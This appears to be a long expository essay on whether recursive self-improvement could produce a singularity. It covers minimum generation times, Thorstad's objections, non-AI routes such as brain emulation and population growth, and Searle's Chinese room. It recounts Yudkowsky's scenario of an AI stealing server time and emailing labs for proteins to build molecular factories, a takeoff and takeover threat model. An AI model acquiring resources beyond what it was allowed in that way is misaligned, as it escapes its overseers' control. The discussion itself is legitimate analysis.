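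A short doubling time therefore doesn't show that A is about to become infinite. In the sequence above, if each round takes a year, the fifth round multiplies A by 1,807, so A doubles on average every 34 days during that year. In later rounds the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero while the generation time stays at a year, but A remains finite at every date. Ord makes a similar point about growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is always finite, though many people would read the first three months as the start of a hyperbola.

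### Solomonoff's timetable with a floor under it

In Solomonoff's 1985 model, shrinking generation times lead to infinite growth in a finite time. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this period would itself halve once artificial computer scientists equalled the human ones in number and ability. The time it then took to reach infinity depended on spending. It was about four and a half years if a year's budget could buy, at initial prices, as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community. With a tenth of that budget it was about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped applying, and instead forecast growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years.

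Ord's simplified version of the model has the same timetable as Chalmers's example. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and together they take four years.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month, because somebody has to make the chips or wait for a training run. The first five rounds are unaffected. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, takes a month instead.

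| Round | Speed afterwards (start = 1) | End of round with no floor | End of round with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 3.875 years |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 years | 3.96 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 4.29 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes before the end of year 4 | 5.13 years |

From 3.875 years onwards, speed doubles once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth, so the strict singularity due at four years never happens. People would still struggle to keep up, because the computers would become 4,096 times as fast every year and reach the millionfold level only 14 months late.

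Ord thinks it very likely that the rounds of improvement have a minimum length, and he expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through phases. At first, progress is exponential at the rate human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, now at machine speed, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

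### Loops of seconds and loops of decades

AI has no single generation time, meaning the time one round of improvement takes, because AI can improve AI by several routes at once. The quickest is to rewrite the scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it instructions, tools and memory. Ord estimates that a round of this takes seconds. A round that improves pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. Better chip designs don't help until a factory has made the chips. Developing a replacement for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

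Slower loops limit the fastest one. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Someone then has to train a better model, and later build better chips, before the agent can improve much further. AI might speed up these slower loops too, for instance by shortening training, but Ord expects that gain to reach a limit as well. He wants the leading AI companies to report their generation times so that regulators can see how close each loop is to its minimum time.

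*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a feedback loop in physics whose speed depended on how long each cycle took. In Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile, which first ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, when short-lived products of fission broke down. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because the reaction depended on these delayed neutrons, its output doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

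Yudkowsky means this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but he borrows the term "prompt critical" for an AI that can quickly use each improvement to make further ones. It could do this by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, without waiting for new chip factories. He argues that by the time these quick gains ran out, the AI would be intelligent enough to speed up the slower ways of improving itself. In his scenario, it works out how to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories.

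AI has since become very good at predicting protein structures, and no takeoff followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because these systems were specialized and could not redesign themselves. But it shows that having one of the impressive abilities on the list is not enough to shorten the slow loops.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that their growth would then accelerate for long enough to produce a singularity.

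He begins by placing the burden of proof on the hypothesis's supporters. The hypothesis requires growth to continue until machines exceed people by roughly as much as people exceed mice, and even exponential growth may be too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Rapid growth also tends to stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

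In a discussion of the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, one commenter argued that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run, so it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. The commenter conceded that this is evidence about economic output, not intelligence. Another asked why the acceleration had to be "sustained", since a few days might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but no break in history. The two sides are measuring different things, because a burst that is short in years can still include many doublings. Solomonoff's timetable, for example, fits ten doublings into less than four years. Thorstad's argument requires the doublings to run out early, and a burst's short duration does not show that they do.

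Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, the effect Jones's β measures. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, held only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problem, so an AI researcher would face it too.

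That is true, but it does not show that progress would slow, because the supply of research may grow faster than the difficulty of doubling intelligence. Thorstad had argued on his blog that if each doubling is harder than the last, the pace of doubling must fall. The first commenter pointed out the mistake, and the published paper does not make it. In his own semiconductor example, Moore's law went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took only around 14% more research than the one before. If computers had been doing the research, progress would have sped up as long as each doubling of their power raised their research output by more than 14%. The corresponding figure for AI software may be quite different.

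Thorstad uses the same history more successfully against Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort that people and machines apply, divided by "recalcitrance", the problem's resistance to that effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives r = 1, and r = 2 requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom justified a fall by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, while effort stayed about constant. In the working-paper version, Thorstad (2022) replies that effort had not been constant, since it took eighteen times as much research to keep chips improving. This history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising, which removes the support for the steeper version of Bostrom's model.

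Thorstad also denies that computers' intelligence has grown in proportion to their hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

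Part of this depends on the scale, as it did for Hutter's chess program. Ord notes that Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Switching to a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a strict singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date. The commenters' economic argument is a better answer because it doesn't depend on how intelligent each machine is. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them becomes cleverer. It would be surprising if twice as many competent researchers got less than 14% more done, but much less surprising if one researcher with twice as long to think got that little extra done.

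Yudkowsky had considered a harsher version, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". If most search problems are exponentially large, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only about log(w), and reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later returns are barely higher. He replied that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to make our ancestors cleverer. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans then built on their discoveries for millennia without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, which an AI could do with its own.

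He admits that the comparison is drastically oversimplified. It also concerns the returns to natural selection, which may tell us little about the returns to a mind working on its own design. And it covers only two steps, so Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers's example of Turing was local applies here too. Ord's mathematics extends the complaint to every measurement of returns over a limited range, since none can confirm or rule out an explosion unless the person measuring already knows the shape of the curve beyond that range. A measured r is still some evidence for acceleration if it is above 1, and some evidence against it if it is below 1.

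Thorstad's remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up enormously and one-tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Transistors have shrunk to about ten times the width of an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that engineers struggle to remove. Yudkowsky points out that an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push out the rod inserted to stop the reaction. This makes bottlenecks less permanent than they look, but does not eliminate them. The limits on transistors need not stop better software from running on existing chips, though it is unknown how far software can improve before it reaches its own limits.

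Thorstad claims only that the singularity hypothesis lacks support, not that it is impossible. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond in part by separating a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Ord takes a position between them, although his mathematics does more than Thorstad's to rule out infinite growth. In July 2026 he told interviewer Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the stress on "probably".

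### What the loop requires besides an able machine

An intelligence explosion also depends on conditions that are not abilities. Research effort must grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and it must keep doing so for many doublings. The rounds of improvement must also be short enough for those doublings to take years rather than centuries. Difficulty depends on the problem, and the length of a round depends partly on factories and training runs. Strong AI, whether that means a machine that matches people at everything or one that has a mind, is therefore not sufficient by itself, because β could be too high or the rounds too slow.

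It is harder to tell from the equations whether strong AI is necessary. They include research labour but not understanding, conversation or breadth. But the step L = C × A assumes human-level ability in at least one demanding field, AI research. Solomonoff makes this assumption explicit. In his account, the runaway starts once machines match the computer science community, and those machines need near-human ability only in the fields for which people designed them, such as mathematics and science.

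The different senses of "singularity" require different amounts of acceleration. The strict sense requires generation times to shrink towards zero, so any minimum generation time rules it out. An intelligence explosion in the core sense can still happen with a minimum, as the monthly doublings show, if the gains from round to round do not dwindle. Vinge's sense requires only that some intelligence pass the human level, which could happen with r = 0.5, given enough time and no ceiling below that level. The loose sense requires the least. Ord notes that if AI only let researchers follow the path they would have taken anyway, but ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, with no acceleration after the initial jump.

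## Routes to a singularity without artificial intelligence

The growth equation applies to any researchers who can use their results to become better researchers, including human ones. Vinge accordingly treated AI as only one of four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence. His 1993 list was:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as one superhuman intelligence
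- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

In later notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) rearranged the list, treating biology and interfaces as two forms of intelligence amplification (IA). This was his name for making people more intelligent instead of building intelligent machines. He also added a route through vast numbers of tiny networked sensors and processors embedded in ordinary objects. Vinge (2010) called this route "Digital Gaia" and thought it a credible path to the singularity.

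Vinge expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people, so he thought building on the human mind should be easier than working out what it is and then constructing a machine that reproduces all of it. IA was also already under way, often without its developers noticing. In 1993 he guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even an offline one, could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

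He had also hoped that IA would be safer, but was left unsure. Amplified researchers might be able to keep up with events as a runaway approached. However, amplifying a few individuals would create what one of his reviewers called a "rather sinister elite", and humans evolved over millions of years to be aggressive, while a machine designed from scratch might lack that aggression.

Although IA is easier to start, it would lead to runaway growth in intelligence only if enhanced people could further enhance their successors, over many short rounds.

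### Better brains

Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational ways to enhance a brain, and he agrees that a loop is possible, since enhanced people might find methods of enhancement that nobody today could find. But each round of genetic enhancement would take about 25 years, the time an improved embryo needs to grow into a more capable geneticist. If each generation were 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations, or more than 1,200 years. Drugs would be quicker because they work on adults, but a new drug typically takes about a decade to develop and test, so 49 rounds would still take nearly five centuries.

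The loop would probably stop well before then. Chalmers expects the speed of biological tissue, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit any enhanced brain. He suspects that biological enhancement would be only the first stage of an intelligence explosion, after which people would either replace the biological parts or design entirely new systems. Vinge had reached much the same view by 2010, writing that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs".

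Little evidence supports this route so far. No known drug or genetic treatment lifts healthy people above the existing human range. Education works, but pupils' brains limit what even a superb teacher can pass on, which is also the objection to the "teaching explosion".

### Wires and networks

Interfaces could improve much faster than brains, because engineers can replace the electronics every few years. In 1993 Vinge estimated that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that tapping the optic nerve might provide about a million. He thought the second would be far harder, since it would need an enormous web of electrodes placed very precisely. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might wire themselves around the electrodes as they grew. Surgeons have since given paralysed people implants that turn brain activity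 into text and speech. These implants restore a lost ability, but they do not make anyone cleverer than an uninjured person with a keyboard.

The writer David Brin, as Vinge paraphrases him, imagined the computer as a "neo-neocortex" that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. If people and computers were linked this closely, each round of improvement would upgrade the hardware and software while the person's contribution stayed about the same, so the computer's share would keep growing.

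Chess shows how intelligence amplification (IA) can turn into automation without anybody choosing it. In 1993 Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to encourage IA research as computer entrants had encouraged AI research. Such teams did well in the "freestyle" tournaments of the mid-2000s, sometimes beating strong programs playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess is a narrow game, though, and people may keep contributing for much longer in research.

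Of the routes that leave brains unaltered, networks have the shortest cycles of improvement, because a better way of sharing ideas can itself spread through the network. Vinge thought in 1993 that radical ideas which once took decades to reach the wider culture were taking about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. He considered the internet the fastest-moving intelligence amplification project and credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, with keeping the world's computers running. By 2010 he had identified the limit, which is that there are only a few billion people, however good the networks, while machines have much more room to improve. Billions of people are now online, and research moves faster as a result, but no single intelligence has emerged from the network.

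### When does an enhanced person count as AI?

Whether the interface route avoids AI depends on whether a person with a brain implant counts as AI. Chalmers admits that it is not obvious whether enhanced brains are AI. For the purposes of his argument, he stipulates that systems with nonbiological components in their thinking count as artificial, including brain implants and "technologically extended minds". By this definition, a surgeon whose memory chip made her more intelligent than anyone alive today would be AI+, but one who reached the same level through altered genes probably would not.

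The stipulation is convenient for Chalmers, who wants his conclusion to cover every way of reaching superintelligence, but it makes the claim that a singularity requires AI+ partly true by definition. Taken literally, it counts Vinge's example of a person with a PhD at a workstation as an artificial system. The network and interface routes become kinds of AI, leaving only drugs, genes, teaching and surgery without implants as alternatives.

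Looking at what the device does by itself gives a less arbitrary answer. If it stores facts and does arithmetic while the person has the ideas, the pair may be superhuman although neither part is strong AI in the ability sense. If the device could do nearly all the intellectual work while the person slept, it is strong AI in that sense, and the implant is only the way it communicates. Because the device is the part that keeps improving, a pair of the first kind would tend to become one of the second.

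### Brain emulation

Brain emulation is the hardest route to classify, because the machine's abilities would come from a copied brain rather than a theory of intelligence. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

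A working emulation of an ordinary adult would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, which concerns ability, because it could do any intellectual work that adult can do. Whether it would be strong AI in Searle's sense, which requires a mind, is disputed. Searle argued that an emulation could reproduce the brain's behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicated the brain's computational structure as well as its outputs would also duplicate the important internal aspects of mentality. If emulation did bring about a singularity, it would therefore involve strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, but might not in Searle's.

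Emulation would not start an intelligence explosion by itself, either, because each round of an explosion has to produce something better than its builder, and a perfect copy is only as good as the original. Chalmers concludes that some other method, such as modifying the copies, has to supplement emulation. Copying would still provide labour. If a computer ran an emulated researcher a hundred times faster than a living person, the emulation would do a decade of work in about five weeks, and the owners could run as many copies as their hardware allowed. Those researchers might then find the missing method. That would be a labour explosion of the kind that growth models describe, with scanned people in place of designed software.

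Current brain emulations are far from reproducing a human researcher. The largest complete wiring diagram of an adult animal's brain described in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, is that of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from this map in 2024. They used images to predict which synapses excite and which inhibit, and set the strength of each link by counting synapses. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a fly that tastes sugar. The team then tested the model's predictions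 by activating neurons in live flies, and some predictions held while others failed.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a brain model based on that work to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Another fly map was released later that year, followed by many demonstrations, including one of a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

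The obstacles to emulating a human brain are mainly in measurement. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and that most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Mapping has become much cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Costs may well keep falling, partly because AI does more of the tracing, so this route already relies on narrow AI. In what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates, Chalmers allowed a century for simulating individual cells, their connections and their plasticity, another for whatever remained inside neurons and in the brain's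 overall structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. AI that does not copy the brain seems likely to arrive much sooner.

### The people explosion

One loop has run for most of history with no machine minds at all. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the observation that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food. People communicate, so they can form coalitions and play against nature as a team. The authors therefore supposed that the growth rate of the human population rises with its size, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates covering about two thousand years. In round numbers, the population in year t was

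N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when N becomes infinite. The growth almost exactly matches r = 2, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The estimated date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the choice of Friday 13 November was a joke. That date was also von Foerster's birthday, according to *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the University of Illinois alumni association.

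The formula predicted population well for a surprisingly long time. The table compares it with figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990, and with rounded United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
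| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Von Foerster and his coauthors, who were electrical engineers, gave no detailed account of why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Kremer gave one in two steps. First, an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If everybody has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast in percentage terms. Second, for most of history better technology led to a larger population instead of lasting gains in income. When a new crop raised incomes above subsistence, families grew until land became scarce and incomes fell back. If land's share of output is a third, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people. Together, these steps make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which again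 gives r = 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point of extra population growth per year. The earliest estimates are little better than guesses, and a participant in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that the regressions show only that growth sped up. A stronger test compares societies that had no contact with each other and so could not borrow ideas. Kremer found that those with more land, and hence more people at the start, later had faster technological progress.

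The second step, in which new ideas lead to more people, failed in the twentieth century. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to new technology. As ideas come faster, births cannot keep up and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, perhaps because higher wages mean parents give up more income to care for them and because parents invest more in education. New ideas then make people richer without adding many more people. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to an essay from the funder Open Philanthropy. Population itself did not drop below the 1960 curve until around 1993.

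Biological limits would have stopped the population from following the curve even if parents had kept wanting large families. A year before its doomsday, the formula required the population to grow at 99% a year, but pregnancy lasts nine months and only about a quarter of people are women of childbearing age. Population growth, seen as a self-improvement loop, therefore has a minimum generation time. Von Foerster and colleagues had urged governments to halve the birth rate and had joked about a "peoplo-stat" to control it. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly under half its 1960 level, reached mostly without any such device. According to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026), the United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline, so population growth offers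 no route to a singularity for the foreseeable future.

AI systems that do research could restore the feedback loop in which better ideas lead to more researchers, without the twenty years it takes to raise a human one.

### Hanson's shortcut

Economic output might accelerate even without a growing population. In the discussion of economic history, a participant who had modelled world output since 10,000 BC estimated that its growth rate rose with output to the power 0.55. This corresponds to an r of about 1.55, and because r is above 1, the curve also reaches infinity. But when fitted to data up to 1700, the same model predicted a smaller economy in 1820 than the actual one. The participant accepted that growth may have come in separate jumps, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that there may be no more of them.

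The economist Robin Hanson reads the jumps more optimistically. *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, argues that superintelligence within centuries follows from extending historical trends, with no special argument about machines designing machines. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to a few months. IQ scores had also been rising by about three points a decade in rich countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Hanson added that curing diseases depends on the capacity of a whole civilization, which already far exceeds that of our distant ancestors.

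Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored how long the gains would take. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which he thought could reach AI+ levels at best. Scores have since started to fall in some countries, including Norway. Even if the gains continued, the average person after three centuries would score 190 on today's scale, where 100 is average and 15 points is one standard deviation. About one person in a billion scores that high, so the average person would be roughly level with the handful of highest scorers alive now. That is still far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers granted that culture may have produced a gap of that size, but only over something like 100,000 years, and he saw no argument that it could happen in a few centuries.

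The two earlier jumps in Hanson's trend make a third conceivable, but they do not show what would cause it. A jump to output doubling every few months is hard to imagine with human workers alone. If output doubled every three months and the workforce stayed the same size, each worker would have to produce sixteen times as much after a year. Machines would have to do nearly all of the work, including much of the thinking. Hanson's trend is therefore better evidence that a singularity could happen than that it could happen without AI.

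### Which singularities people could reach alone

A singularity in the loose sense, a change too great to predict, does not need AI. The industrial revolution transformed life in ways that nobody in 1700 could have predicted, and better networks or another burst of invention could bring a similar change. A singularity in Vinge's sense, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, is also possible without AI, since nothing known rules out a biologically enhanced person who outthinks everyone alive today. That would take decades at least, and AI would probably surpass human intelligence sooner.

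A singularity in the core sense is much harder to reach. Human generations and drug trials make the biological loop too slow for an explosion, and the population loop broke when families shrank. Networks and interfaces can improve quickly, but mostly because their machines improve. Emulation could supply researchers fast enough, but it would create strong AI in the ability sense. The remaining possibility is a mixed team, in which people direct AI systems that are still well short of human breadth but good enough to speed up their own improvement.

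## Whether the machine must have a mind or understand itself

In a team of people and AI systems, the people understand what the team is trying to do. As AI systems take over more of the research, that human understanding could cease to be part of it. Some philosophers think a computer running a program has no mind and so can't replace that understanding, which limits what it could ever do. Others think a machine could manage without a mind but would need detailed knowledge of its own workings.

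### What the Chinese room shows

In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle imagines answering questions about stories in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rulebook. He also answers questions about stories in English, in the ordinary way. To people outside the room, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that following the rules gives it no understanding either.

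The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this to three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Many critics accept that Searle would not understand Chinese but deny that this settles the matter. According to the "systems reply", he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

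The philosopher David Cole has a better version of the reply. If the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what he had for breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle. If the same program also answers in Korean, the Korean speaker might have different memories and deny knowing any Chinese. So if anyone understands these questions, it is a separate mind that the running program creates, and Searle's own ignorance is no evidence about that mind. Others, including Penrose, find it incredible that following rules could create a second mind. Neither side has an experiment that would settle this.

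Even if Searle is right, his conclusion is narrower than people often assume. He denies only that running the right program is enough for a machine to think. He says that a machine could "obviously" think, because brains are machines, and he allows that engineers might build an artificial brain that thinks, perhaps with a different chemistry.

The Chinese room thought experiment also assumes that the room answers perfectly, since bad answers would give nobody a reason to think it understood Chinese. The experiment therefore cannot show that a machine without a mind must perform badly.

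### A chip designer with no inner life

This gap between performance and understanding is what allows Chalmers to measure intelligence by behaviour alone. A chip designer shows whether that is legitimate.

Suppose the people outside the room ask for a faster processor instead of asking about hamburgers. The man follows his rules and hands back a long string of symbols. A factory reads the string as a circuit layout and makes the chip, which is twice as fast as the old one. The people then replace the man with a computer that runs the same rulebook on the new chip, and it produces the next layout in half the time. Whether a layout works does not depend on whether its author knew what a transistor was.

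The man in the room has a real precedent. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of written instructions that a person could carry out without knowing the game. People can argue over whether the person, the paper or nobody is playing chess, but an opponent who is checkmated has still lost.

Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion requires a mind therefore has to explain what the mind would change in the file. Some designs may be so difficult that no rulebook could produce them without understanding, but Searle's argument doesn't support that claim about the limits of rulebooks. Alternatively, the mind might work through a nonphysical process that nobody can copy, though Chalmers saw little evidence for this.

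In his later writing, Searle distinguished features of the world that exist whatever anybody thinks, such as mass, from features that exist only relative to observers, such as money. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) discusses his use of this distinction against claims about intelligent computers. For Searle, a computer's intelligence is like money because it consists only in people treating the machine's outputs as intelligent. But if the computer designs a new chip, the chip's speed is like mass. The next machine will still run twice as fast on that chip, even if the computer that designed it is intelligent only in the eyes of its users.

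The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that intelligence requires understanding, not just processing information. Chalmers replied that his argument also works if intelligence means understanding. Copying a brain would then give a machine human-level understanding, and machines that understood more could build machines that understood more still. Searle would deny that a program could understand, but his view allows that a machine with the brain's causal powers could. The objection might therefore change what the machines would have to be made of, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion could not happen.

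### Goals without desires

The better argument for requiring a mind concerns motives. In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*. Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review, includes Searle's concession that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying planes or winning at chess. But he thought a machine could not set out to destroy people without real malice, and that real malice requires consciousness. Superintelligent computers, he wrote, would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

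Searle was writing about a machine uprising, but his point also applies to self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would take many rounds of machines building their successors, and if none of those machines wants anything, it is unclear why any of them would do so.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) answers that Searle had the wrong scenario in mind. Bostrom is imagining a machine that gets steadily better at proposing and ranking sequences of actions and at building models that predict the results, not one that becomes more human until it resents its makers. Companies would have commercial reasons to develop both abilities and to apply them to AI design. Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He believes that a machine could have real intentionality,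 meaning thoughts that are about something, but he does not rely on this.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, says that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He explains that when a system optimizes over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, if a system's objective for designing a chip includes speed and cost but not heat, it may, without any hostile intent, produce a cheap, fast chip that scorches the circuit board.

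A chess program can pursue a goal without desiring it. If its opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it looks for another, and it continues until the game ends. Searle would say that the program isn't literally trying to win and that any purpose belongs to the people who wrote it. He may be right, but a purpose supplied by people is enough to keep a process going. A company that wants a better AI model can instruct the current one to work on it and give its successor the same instruction. If Searle is right, people are wholly responsible for the result, which matters for ethics and law but does not slow the cycle of improvement.

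### Whether discovery needs a self

Logan and Braga argue in "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes" (2017), reprinted in their edited collection *AI and the Singularity* (2020), that a machine without a self could not make scientific breakthroughs. They start from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's view that an intelligent being must have a sense of self. Deacon defines information as "about something for something toward some end", and a computer has no self to which its data could mean anything. Without a self, they argue, a machine has no purposes, and so no curiosity, intuition or imagination. Science needs all of these, because logic can only restate what is already in its assumptions, while a breakthrough such as relativity replaces the assumptions.

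They also describe an episode from the detection of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding stars give off. In 2017 a detector at Hanford, Washington, registered what looked like two neutron stars merging, but software reported nothing from the other two detectors. The scientist Reed Essick went back through the data from the detector at Livingston, Louisiana, and found the signal, which the software had thrown out because of a glitch at the same moment. The merger was in the blind spot of the third detector, near Pisa.

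Much of Logan and Braga's essay has no bearing on an intelligence explosion. Their list of what intelligence includes, which they acknowledge is subjective, contains joy, aesthetics and humour, but designing chips doesn't require most of the items. They also allow that a different kind of singularity, one that did not try to duplicate human intelligence, is "altogether possible", though they do not discuss it. Chalmers's restated argument describes that kind, in which an ability amplifies itself whatever else the machine lacks.

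Their claim about imagination matters, since AI research needs new ideas. But they confuse the rules a computer follows with the results it can reach by following them. Every step in a program may be mechanical while the program as a whole makes guesses, tests them and keeps the ones that work. That procedure is not limited to consequences of what its programmers already believed.

One of their own examples illustrates this. They describe a program that played the board game Go against itself for three days and then beat an earlier version, which had defeated a human champion, by 100 games to none. (They credit OpenAI, but the program was AlphaGo Zero, from Google's DeepMind.) The program had no sense of self and no wish to win, yet it found better strategies than its predecessor had learned with the help of human games.

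Logan and Braga answer that a game is a closed system with fixed rules, while science is open. The distinction is fair, and some AI research is open in this sense. But much of it has a score, as Go does. A new training method either lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance or it does not. In the gravitational-wave episode, a persistent scientist did better than software with a fixed rule for discarding glitches, but a program could also go back and check discarded data.

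### Minds beyond computation

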